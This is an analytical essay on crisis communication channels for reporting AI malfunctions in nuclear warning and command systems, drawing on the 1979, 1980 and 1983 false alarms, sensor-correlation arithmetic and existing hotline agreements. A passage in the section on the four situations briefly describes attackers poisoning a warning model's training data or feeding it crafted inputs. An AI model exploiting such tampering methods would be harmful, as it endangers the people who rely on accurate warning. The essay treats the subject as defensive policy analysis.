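# Crisis communication channels for AI malfunctions in nuclear systems, and what provably secure software can guarantee

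## Nuclear command systems, the AI in them, and what a hotline is for

A crisis communication channel is a standing link between two governments, kept ready for quick contact when a misunderstanding might lead to war. The best known connects Washington and Moscow and dates from 1963. A nuclear-armed state can use such a link to explain an event, such as a test launch or an accident, that a rival's sensors may have detected and its officers misread. It may also need to explain an AI malfunction, which is an output or action of a machine-learning component that its operators did not intend, whether from error, unfamiliar input or tampering. If a malfunction occurs in a state's warning or command system, the state may have to tell its rival within minutes, and the rival has to decide whether to believe it.

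The security of the equipment at each end also matters, because a forged warning could do more harm than no warning. Formal verification is a demanding way to check the software in such equipment. It produces a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies a precise mathematical statement of what it must and must not do.

### One warning, from sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response, and send orders to its nuclear forces or withhold them. More is public about the American system than about any other. By some estimates it has 250 separate parts. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from a US think tank, gives the rule that governs all of them: the forces must always be able to carry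 out a launch that the President orders, and must never launch by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict, because every check that makes an accidental launch less likely also delays an intended one.

If a missile is launched from a silo in Siberia, American infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Once the engines have burned out, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missile as it coasts.

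A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment then combines the satellite and radar data with readings from sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so that officers can judge whether North America, US assets or US allies are under attack. If the data look serious, the military command centre in the Pentagon opens a series of scripted conference calls. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study by a former Pentagon space adviser, sets out their order. The first calls deal only with the warning data. As signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference works on the response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. Together, the calls connect the President, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters that runs the nuclear forces.

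The President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide is always close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications gear. The President proves his identity with codes from a card kept on or near him, and chooses among options that planners prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis. The order then goes out as an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, over several radio and satellite paths at once. Aircraft trailing long antennas send it at very low frequency, because those signals reach submarines under water. Crews check the message in pairs before they act. Bombers can still turn back after launch, unlike land-based missiles.

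All of this has to happen within the incoming weapon's flight time, which Hays puts at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only a few minutes for some submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles. A call to or from the rival capital has to happen in the same minutes, and it needs the attention of the same few people who are busy with the conferences.

### Why two kinds of sensor, and what launch under attack means

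American warning officers look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. This practice is officially called "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Reflected sunlight may cause a false alarm on an infrared sensor, and space debris may cause one on a radar, but a single natural cause will rarely produce both at the same time and in the same place.

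Some invented numbers show how much independent sensors reduce the risk of a false alarm, and how easily that protection is lost. Suppose each of two kinds of sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a phantom attack during some tense period. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both show one is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose a single program merges both data streams and has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of generating a phantom by itself. For officers who see only the merged picture, the chance of a false "confirmed" attack rises to about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times higher, although neither sensor has changed. Whether a merging program, AI or otherwise, makes warning safer therefore depends a good deal on whether somebody can still look at the two raw feeds separately. Hays also worries that automated speed may lead people to bypass the sensors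 they need for corroboration.

Radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon, so radar confirmation comes later than the infrared alert, and a president who waits for it has fewer minutes left. In long-standing US military usage, "launch under attack" means firing after sensors have warned of an attack but before the first warhead lands, so that the silo-based missiles are gone before the incoming warheads can destroy them. Hays calls a launch on confirmed warning "launch on tactical warning" and keeps "launch under attack" for a response after the first nuclear explosions on US or allied soil. His third option is to ride out the whole strike and answer later. It matters which sense of "launch under attack" a document uses, because a false alarm could start a war only under the older one, since Hays's requires nuclear explosions to have occurred.

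The United States deliberately does not disclose which option it would prefer. According to Hays, its plans contain elements of all three. A rival who wants to report a malfunction therefore has to assume the short timetable may apply.

### Where AI is, and where people only think it is

Warning systems have used automation for decades. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s American satellites automatically recognised missile plumes by their infrared signature. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present early-warning systems as semi-automated. None of this requires machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules, making its errors harder to foresee. A report that a country has "automated" its warning system therefore does not establish whether the system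 uses AI.

The US government has confirmed fairly little. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that most of that adoption has not happened yet. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed current efforts at the command's annual symposium. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, modernising NC3 and integrating AI were separate items on his list, so they should not be read as one programme.

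The evidence differs by function. For sensor fusion, the merging of data from many sensors into one picture, Hays cites official accounts of exploratory work. The Space Force describes work on telling real threats from debris and solar reflections, and the Missile Defense Agency describes work on algorithms that sort out missile trajectories in clutter. These experiments do not establish that a machine-learning model is now part of the warning chain that would alert the President.

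AI adoption is further along in intelligence analysis. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have AI tools pick out objects in surveillance data, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a War on the Rocks interview with the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, describes recent American use of AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. That was conventional war, but the Pentagon's definition of NC3 begins with "situation monitoring", which draws on classified intelligence and open sources as well as missile-warning sensors. An AI-written assessment of what the other side's forces are doing could therefore reach a president in a crisis even if no nuclear system contained AI. This seems the most likely way for an AI error to affect a nuclear decision at present, and an inventory of "nuclear AI" would miss it.

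The evidence for AI in decision support is less firm. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, included "advanced decision support technology" in its plans for NC3, which may or may not mean AI. Hays imagines tools that would model paths of escalation and simulate an adversary's reactions almost in real time. In communications, he reports that the next generation of hardened military satellites is to leave room for AI, and he suggests programs that would detect jamming and reroute messages without waiting for an operator. He rates automatic rerouting a medium risk because it might accidentally cut off a key decision-maker. He rates predicting when antennas and other equipment need maintenance a low risk. These are mostly proposals and illustrations. Defending NC3 networks against hackers is a partial exception, since Scharre and Depp name it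 as an area where work has continued even though nuclear AI in general is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, by contrast, argues from contracting records and commanders' remarks that AI is entering the systems that predict a launch before it happens, and with them the plans for disabling missiles on the ground. This is a journalist's inference, but it matters because a false prediction would come earlier than a false detection, and there would be no missile track to check it against. By Hays's own summary, Washington has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

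Nearly all of this evidence is American. People discussing Russia usually mention Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system designed to send launch orders even if the leadership had been destroyed. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US arms control officials, begins its history there. Perimeter is evidence of automation, but it doesn't show whether Russian warning centres use machine learning today.

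Because of this secrecy, a government that reports "an AI component in our warning system has failed" may also be revealing for the first time that the component exists. Some officials will hesitate to send such a report, and the receiving side may have no prior knowledge to judge it against.

### What states have promised about human control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in charge. The promises differ in how much of the system they cover.

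The American commitment is fairly broad. In the 2022 review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action that is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about beginning or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch decision to the warning data and advice behind it. In section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress added a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three areas where that might happen: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that humans must take positive action to execute a president's order.

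Britain and France use similar language. They affirm a long-standing policy of keeping humans in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

The understanding that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached on 16 November 2024 is narrower. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the decision itself. A state could use a machine-learning model for all of its missile detection and still comply, provided that a person made the final choice. The understanding is also not a treaty, and Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

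The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope of the texts on this subject but the weakest backing. The Assembly demanded that human control and oversight continue over all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI in them. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it does not bind states. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation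 had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step toward "a global governance regime".

Suppose a fusion model mistakes reflected sunlight for a salvo of missiles. The duty officers distrust it, check the radar feed, and cancel the alarm after six minutes. Humans were in control throughout, so the state has kept every promise listed above. But in those six minutes some bomber crews may have started their engines, and the rival's satellites may have recorded it. None of these texts requires the first state to give its rival an explanation, sets a time limit for one, or names an office to call. The UN resolution comes nearest. Its preamble lists "malfunction" among the dangers of AI, and its operative part invites states to voluntarily inform "relevant forums" about their policies and how they carry them out, but does not mention incidents. The resolution also calls for confidence-building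 measures, which diplomats could use to negotiate a duty to report failures.

The gap is understandable, because people who draft statements on human control are thinking about a machine that launches missiles, and a false picture that humans catch in time looks like a success. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues more generally that agreements still have to turn the political principle into "operational safeguards". A procedure for reporting malfunctions would be one of these.

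### What a hotline is for

The word "hotline" is used for several kinds of link. A leaders' hotline connects heads of state or government directly, so that they can tell each other whatever they choose in a crisis. A military line connects defence ministries or commands, so that officers can explain what particular forces are doing. A notification centre is a permanently staffed office that exchanges messages with its counterpart in agreed formats, often because a treaty requires it. The US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres are examples.

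The first hotline was set up because messages had travelled too slowly in a crisis. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders had to bargain through embassies, coded telegrams and translators. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 26 October took most of a day to get from Moscow to President Kennedy. Two days later Khrushchev had his offer to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio because a broadcast was faster than the diplomatic route. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. The link used teleprinters because its designers preferred text to speech. A written message gives the translator exact wording and the reader time to think.

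The delay of 1962 was survivable because that crisis lasted thirteen days, whereas a false warning of an intercontinental attack leaves half an hour at most. In that time, a channel can carry the other government's account of what it is doing and why, which satellites and radars cannot supply. That account may be a lie, since an attacker has every reason to report a malfunction while its missiles are in the air. A link that only delivers messages quickly does not help the receiver tell an honest report from a deceptive one.

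## Recognising a malfunction and deciding whether to warn the other side

A government can report a malfunction only after its officers notice it, and they usually notice the symptom long before anyone finds the cause. During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers doubted their screens almost at once and rejected the alarms within minutes. Engineers then spent days or months looking for the fault. A government that warns its rival in time can therefore describe what has happened, but it can rarely explain why. What else the warning should contain depends on whose system malfunctioned and what each side can already see.

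### Four situations that need different messages

Suppose a state's warning system reports an attack and its officers soon doubt the report. The rival knows whether it has launched anything, but probably does not know about the alarm. The state could ask the rival what it is doing, or briefly tell it that officers are checking a sensor report and that nobody has ordered an attack. If the officers cancel the alarm before any forces move, the rival has nothing to misread, and the government can take its time deciding whether to mention the alarm.

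This changes as soon as the rival can see a result, such as bombers starting their engines, a command aircraft taking off or, at worst, a missile leaving its silo. The rival may then learn of the act before the responsible government works out that a machine caused it. AI could widen that gap. *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (Kahn, 2022) warns that it may be hard to tell whether an action was planned, particularly if the state using an automated system understands it poorly. The government's message should name the act, make clear whether anyone ordered it and describe what commanders are doing to reverse it, but an explanation can follow days later.

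A state may also see signs that its rival's system has failed, for example aircraft scattering from their bases on a quiet day. The observing state knows that it has launched nothing, and its rival needs to hear this most, because the rival's officers may believe they are under attack. Its warning should say so and list what it has observed, even though the list reveals something about its satellites. The warning should not offer a diagnosis, which could easily be wrong. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the White House that American officers had held an emergency conference in March 1980 about a missile launched from the Kuril Islands, because the area it might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Soviet navy was training its crews, and nothing had failed on either side. Russian officers had a similar scare in 1995 over a Norwegian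 research rocket.

If a third party is tampering with either side's system, only the third party knows it at first, and each side is likely to suspect the other. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, describes attackers who corrupt a model's training data or break into the live data it receives. It adds that such attackers benefit from a "liar's dividend", because decision-makers who suspect some of their data may stop trusting all of it. In this case, the message to the rival should report signs of interference without naming a culprit and ask the rival to check its own sensors independently. The sender should also repeat the message by a second route, because whoever broke into the warning system may have broken into the channel too.

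### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings, showed a massive Soviet attack. So did screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape.

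In a memo kept in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers found out that the alarm was false. Some sensors fed SAC and the Pentagon directly as well as through NORAD's computers, and within sixty seconds officers there had noticed that the two sets of data did not match. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had picked up nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively rejected the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the data to NORAD's assessment. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the President's emergency command aircraft, though the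 President was not aboard.

The cause took far longer to establish. In March 1980 NORAD's commander still could not say whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and he later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. His command had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money for it.

The United States did not tell the Soviet Union about the false alarm. The American press reported it within two days, and on 13 November the Soviet ambassador delivered a complaint from Brezhnev. Brezhnev (1979), in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, referred only to "reports" of the alarm and called such a false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans briefed their NATO allies before replying. On 4 December, 25 days after the alarm, a mid-level American official handed a Soviet diplomat a reply that called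 Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

In many accounts of this alarm, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received a telephone call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 incoming missiles. The story comes second-hand from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, and Brown's memo does not mention it.

The next serious alarm began at SAC at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Two US senators investigated it, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes a display that showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more of them. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions required it after any indication of attack. The display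 cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and each command post saw different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, one level below the meeting that brings in the President, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The routine for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

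Two days later, a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated still listed the cause as undetermined. On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the error by running its computers in the same configuration, which led SAC's crews to start their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, and NORAD's officers had no display of the outgoing messages. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records a smaller version of the same fault on 28 May, six days before the alarm. But in July Brown told Carter that engineers had not been able to make the suspected chip fail again.

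The declassified papers contain no American notice to Moscow about this alarm either. They show instead that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised it with the US ambassador. On 16 June the Soviet ambassador raised it with the Secretary of State, who answered that human judgement prevented any danger of war.

The 1983 alarm was Soviet, and the public evidence for it is thinner. In September of that year, a satellite warning system reported five American intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was probably false. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and little tested. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. The familiar story depends heavily on Petrov's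 later recollections, and summaries disagree about what he did. Messmer writes that Petrov did not report an attack, whereas Kahn writes that he reported the warning to his superiors as an error. In Kahn's version, his superiors could at least weigh his judgement. No public record shows that Moscow told Washington, and the incident became widely known only in the 1990s.

### How machine learning makes a fault harder to recognise

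The 1980 fault was easy to recognise because the faulty chip scattered 2s through messages, producing nonsense that differed between command posts. A machine-learning model that misreads its input would probably produce a more plausible error. Engineers train such a model to describe attacks, so its mistakes take the same form as its correct answers, and if every command post receives its output, they all see the same mistake. The 1979 alarm is a closer precedent. It came from a scenario written to resemble an attack, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the difference. Direct feeds from the sensors showed that the alarm was false, but that check would be weaker if a model processed those feeds too.

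Models can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar input. Saltini, in an essay for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, gives the example of a system that mistakes unusual atmospheric conditions for incoming missiles, or missiles for a meteor. The model's confidence score offers little protection, because the model learned to produce it from the same training examples as its answers. If none of those examples resembled the current input, the score can be high but meaningless. An attacker who understands this can construct input to trigger the error.

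Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, and there have been few nuclear crises to learn from, so developers would have to rely largely on simulated data. The shortage affects testing as much as training. If a system runs for *n* hours without a false alarm, testers can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per thousand hours therefore takes 3,000 hours without a false alarm, or about four months, and showing that it is below one per million hours takes about 340 years. Simulation can supply those hours, but the result then applies to a real crisis only to the extent that the simulation resembles one.

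When NORAD's engineers looked for the fault of June 1980, they could rerun the system, trace the bad digits and identify the faulty part. With a neural network, the kind of model both Saltini and Messmer worry about, engineers can often reproduce a wrong answer if they saved the exact input and version of the model. But they may still be unable to say why the model gave that answer, or which other inputs would cause the same mistake. A government could then honestly tell its rival that an alarm was false without being able to promise that it won't happen again.

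How far officers would defer to such a system is less certain. Saltini imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029 in which a model with a perfect test record reports a salvo of submarine-launched missiles, nobody has time to check, and the United States retaliates for an attack that never happened. Messmer notes that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human supervision. But Wehsener and colleagues ran an exercise in which players trusted human advice more than machine advice. The researchers suggest that familiarity may gradually reduce this distrust, which seems plausible. Petrov distrusted his system partly because it was new, and an officer whose system has been right for ten years would not have that reason.

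None of this rules out using AI in warning systems. Messmer thinks faster pattern recognition could give leaders more time to decide. The benefit depends on whether officers can still catch the model's errors within that time.

### How much one alarm should change anyone's mind

A single alarm can be weak evidence of an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance that a real attack begins in a given hour is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. In 100 million such hours there would be 1,000 real attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. When an officer sees one alarm, the chance that it is a real attack is therefore 990 in 100,990, or about 1%.

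If a second system performs equally well and its errors are independent of the first one's, both would detect the attack in 980 of the 1,000 cases. They would give false alarms in the same hour only about 100 times. Two alarms together would then mean a real attack in 980 cases out of 1,080, or about 91%.

Finally, suppose both systems use the same AI model, and the model misleads both of them in 10% of false alarms. The number of double false alarms rises from 100 to about 10,000. Of the roughly 11,000 double alarms, 980, or about 9%, now come from real attacks. The officer's screens look the same as they did in the 91% case. Unless she knows that the two systems share a model, she will believe an attack is about ten times as likely as it is.

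If one system gives an alarm but a working, independent system detects nothing, that is also strong evidence of a false alarm. It lowers the chance of a real attack to about 1 in 10,000. Evidence of this kind settled the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

These answers depend heavily on the starting figure. A chance of 1 in 100,000 per hour adds up to about 8% over a year, so it already describes a tense period. The table compares it with a severe crisis, in which the chance is 1 in 1,000 per hour.

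| What the officer sees | Chance of real attack, starting from 1 in 100,000 per hour | Starting from 1 in 1,000 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, second system silent | 0.01% | 1% |
| One alarm, no second system | 1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, shared AI model | 9% | 91% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column supports a criticism by the political scientist Scott Sagan, summarised by the National Security Archive. Officials were reassured by how calmly officers handled the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Sagan argued that if the same faults had occurred during a serious confrontation, or coincided with a Soviet missile test, jumpier officers might have launched bombers or worse. More training won't remove this danger, because an officer is right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis.

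The assumed rate of false alarms is fairly close to the historical one. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, about nine per 1,000 hours. Only four incidents in the eighteen months to June 1980 reached a threat assessment conference, about one per 3,300 hours. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists five because it includes the repeat on 6 June. The assumed detection rate of 99% can't be checked against history because there has been no attack to detect.

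### Which calls can arrive in time

Submarine-launched missiles leave the least time for a call. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, because a radar had mistaken an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski afterwards that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

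The table below is a rough time budget, in minutes after the supposed launch. It assumes that an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, that a submarine-launched one takes 10, and that the leader wants any launch order to go out at least five minutes before impact. As in the 1979 false alarm, the first signs of doubt appear one minute after the alarm and the full assessment comes six minutes after it. The other delays are guesses that a government could replace with its own exercise results.

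| Step | Intercontinental: last order at minute 25 | Submarine-launched: last order at minute 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Screens report a launch | 2 | 2 |
| Officers see that something is wrong | 3 | 3 |
| A prepared notice reaches the rival's duty officers | 5, in time | 5, with no margin |
| The rival's leader reads that notice | 9, in time | 9, too late |
| A prepared question comes back with an answer | 12, in time | 12, after impact |
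| The rival's leader reads a notice drafted after the full assessment | 18, in time | 18, after impact |
| The two leaders speak through interpreters | 23, barely in time | 23, after impact |

The time limit is the same whether the missile is a false alarm or a real one launched by a malfunction. In a false alarm, the leader whose screens show the missile is under pressure, and asking the other side about it and getting an answer matter most. If the missile is real, the rival's leader is under pressure and needs to hear that nobody ordered the launch.

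For an intercontinental missile, there is time for several kinds of message, provided the duty officers start at the first doubt. If the flight takes only 15 minutes, the low end of Hays's range, the last order comes at minute 10 and only the prepared notice arrives in time. A government that waits for the incident to end formally, which took 32 minutes in June 1980, misses every deadline in the table.

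On these assumptions, no message between leaders arrives in time for a submarine-launched missile. A government has to rely on independent sensors, test notices that both sides exchange beforehand, or a standing decision not to launch on a warning of this kind. There is more time when a malfunction has only sent crews to their aircraft. No missile is in flight, so a notice that takes fifteen or twenty minutes may still reach the rival before it reacts.

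### Whether to tell the rival at all

According to the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy institute, officials in Kennedy's time saw quick communication as an antidote to nuclear war by accident or misunderstanding. By that reasoning, a government should report a malfunction as early as it can. In June 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert, respond with one of their own and set off a chain reaction. One official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Notice of the malfunction would have given Soviet officers an explanation for any American alert they detected.

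The other side may also find out about a malfunction without being told. In 1979 Moscow learned of the American alarm from the press. The New York Times had wrongly reported that the warning was not urgent enough for anyone to inform top officials, which particularly worried Brezhnev. An American message on the first day could have corrected this before he complained.

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), the briefing for NATO allies, gives a reason for officials' reluctance. It warned that Moscow might use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons, just as the alliance was about to decide on new missiles for Europe. Reporting an AI fault carries a further risk, because a rival who learns what caused the fault also learns how to trigger it again. The sender can limit both risks by reporting the effect and withholding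 the cause, which it probably doesn't know yet anyway. The case for warning the other side is harder to make when the malfunction has left a state less able to detect an attack. Its government then has good reason to hide the failure from the country it fears, and may reasonably report only what its forces are doing.

A notice can also cause the alarm it is meant to prevent. A rival that had seen nothing unusual may raise its own alert if it hears that the other side's warning system has reported an attack, and the faulty system may then detect that alert. If governments had reported every doubtful detection in 1979, they would have sent 78 notices, and the rival's duty officers would soon have stopped reading them closely. Governments therefore need a threshold for sending notices. A reasonable one would require a notice when forces have moved in a way the rival can detect, or when an alarm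 has reached the level of a threat assessment conference. At the 1979–80 rate, the second test would have produced about three notices a year. A suspicion that someone has tampered with the rival's system would also justify a notice, since the rival may be in danger without knowing it.

The attack may also be real. A government that writes "we believe this alarm is false" to the country attacking it has revealed that it won't respond in time. The first notice can leave out any judgement about the alarm and state only that certain aircraft have moved as a precaution and that no one has ordered an attack. This is true whether or not the attack is real, and it tells an attacker little it could not learn from its own satellites.

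The conference staff already have too much to do. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the June 1980 data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack while they hunted for the error. Having to write a notice to the rival would add to their work, though a prepared text sent by officers at a separate centre would add very little.

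Most American officials at the time thought there was nothing that needed reporting. In papers that Odom and colleagues passed to Carter, Brown concluded that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Marshal Shulman, who advised the Secretary of State on Soviet affairs, disagreed. In a State Department (1979) memo, he complained of complacency about false alerts and asked whether Washington would not be concerned to learn that a similar alert had led the Soviets to scramble a dozen planes. Brown was right about how that incident ended, but Shulman's point still holds because Moscow could not see the errors or the corrections.

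Shulman also noticed that the alerting procedure made no provision for telling the Secretary of State, even in an all-out attack, so the official in charge of relations with Moscow might have been among the last to hear of an alarm. There is too little time to find him and wait for a draft. A government that wants its notice to arrive in time has to authorise a duty officer to send it, and accept that some notices will prove unnecessary.

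## Choosing among the channels that exist

Once a notice is ready, the duty officer has few channels for sending it. Washington and Moscow have a direct link between their leaders and a pair of notification centres. Most other nuclear rivals have a telephone line at best. The officer also needs to know whether an agreement obliges the government to report the event, because a clear duty would spare officials from arguing over whether to report it when they have no time to do so.

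### Who answers, and in what form

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, the United States proposed communications links between major capitals, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The Moscow–Washington link that followed still carries text and has included email since 2008. Military operators and translators staff the American terminal day and night in the Pentagon's command centre, which also runs the missile-warning conferences. Officers who doubt an alarm are therefore close to the people who can reach Moscow. But the link is for presidents, and its operators cannot write messages of their own.

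The US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres handle messages that don't need a president. The two governments agreed to create them in September 1987 and opened them in 1988. Watch officers staff them at the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry. The agreement requires them to carry certain notices, mainly of missile launches, and a protocol lets each side send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. Washington could already use that clause to report an AI fault without negotiating a new agreement.

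The American centre is awkwardly placed for the job because its watch officers would first have to hear about the malfunction from the Pentagon. A government that plans to use its centre should add it to the list of offices that warning officers call.

China and the United States agreed to set up a telephone line between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. Both require a senior person and an interpreter at the other end. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but they have made little use of it since.

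India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their foreign secretaries, the senior civil servants in their foreign ministries. An older line connects their directors general of military operations, the officers who manage day-to-day activity along the border. Russia's lines with France, Britain and China connect leaders, and the governments have published very little about who answers them.

| Channel | Who answers | Medium | Hours | Events it covers |
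|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington link (1963) | Operators acting for the presidents | Text | Continuous | Anything; main route for urgent notices under the 1971 agreement |
| US and Russian risk reduction centres (1988) | Watch officers | Formatted text | Continuous | Planned missile launches; other messages if the sender chooses |
| US–China leaders' line (1998) | Leaders' offices | Telephone | Not public | Anything |
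| US–China defence line (2008) | Defence ministries | Telephone | Not public | Military matters, with no fixed list |
| India–Pakistan foreign secretaries' line (2004) | Foreign secretaries' offices | Telephone | Not public | Urgent matters, including nuclear accidents |
| India–Pakistan military operations line | Operations directorates | Telephone | Routine calls, others as needed | Border incidents and nuclear accidents |
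| Russia–France (1966) and Russia–Britain (1967) | Leaders' offices | Originally text | Not public | Anything |
| Russia–China (1998) | Leaders' offices | Telephone | Not public | Anything |

### Whether the 1971 agreement covers an AI false alarm

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, often called the accidents agreement. It has no expiry date, and it is the only agreement discussed here that mentions missile-warning systems.

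Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately of "detection by missile warning systems of unidentified objects" or "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". In both cases, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

A false alarm fits the wording about unidentified objects when the warning system has misread something real. In October 1979, an American radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, which is close to what the wording describes. The sunlight that misled the Soviet satellites in 1983 is a harder case because a reflection is hardly an object, although a lawyer could argue that the officers didn't yet know it was a reflection. In November 1979, the sensors had detected nothing at all, so the wording barely applies.

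Machine learning makes the word "unidentified" harder to interpret. A radar operator can report a track that he can't identify, but a classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it may label an unfamiliar track "submarine-launched missile, 97%". On a literal reading, the duty to notify would then not apply, because the object has been identified, even though wrongly. A more sensible reading treats an object as unidentified until officers have confirmed what it is. That would cover most alarms in which a model has misclassified a real signal, during the minutes when a notice can still help.

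"Interference" suggests a cause outside the system, such as jamming or hacking. An attacker who feeds false data to a warning model is clearly interfering with it. Design flaws, strange weather and the faulty chip of June 1980 are not interference. But Article 3 requires only "signs" of interference, and officers who can't explain a model's output can seldom rule out tampering in the first few minutes.

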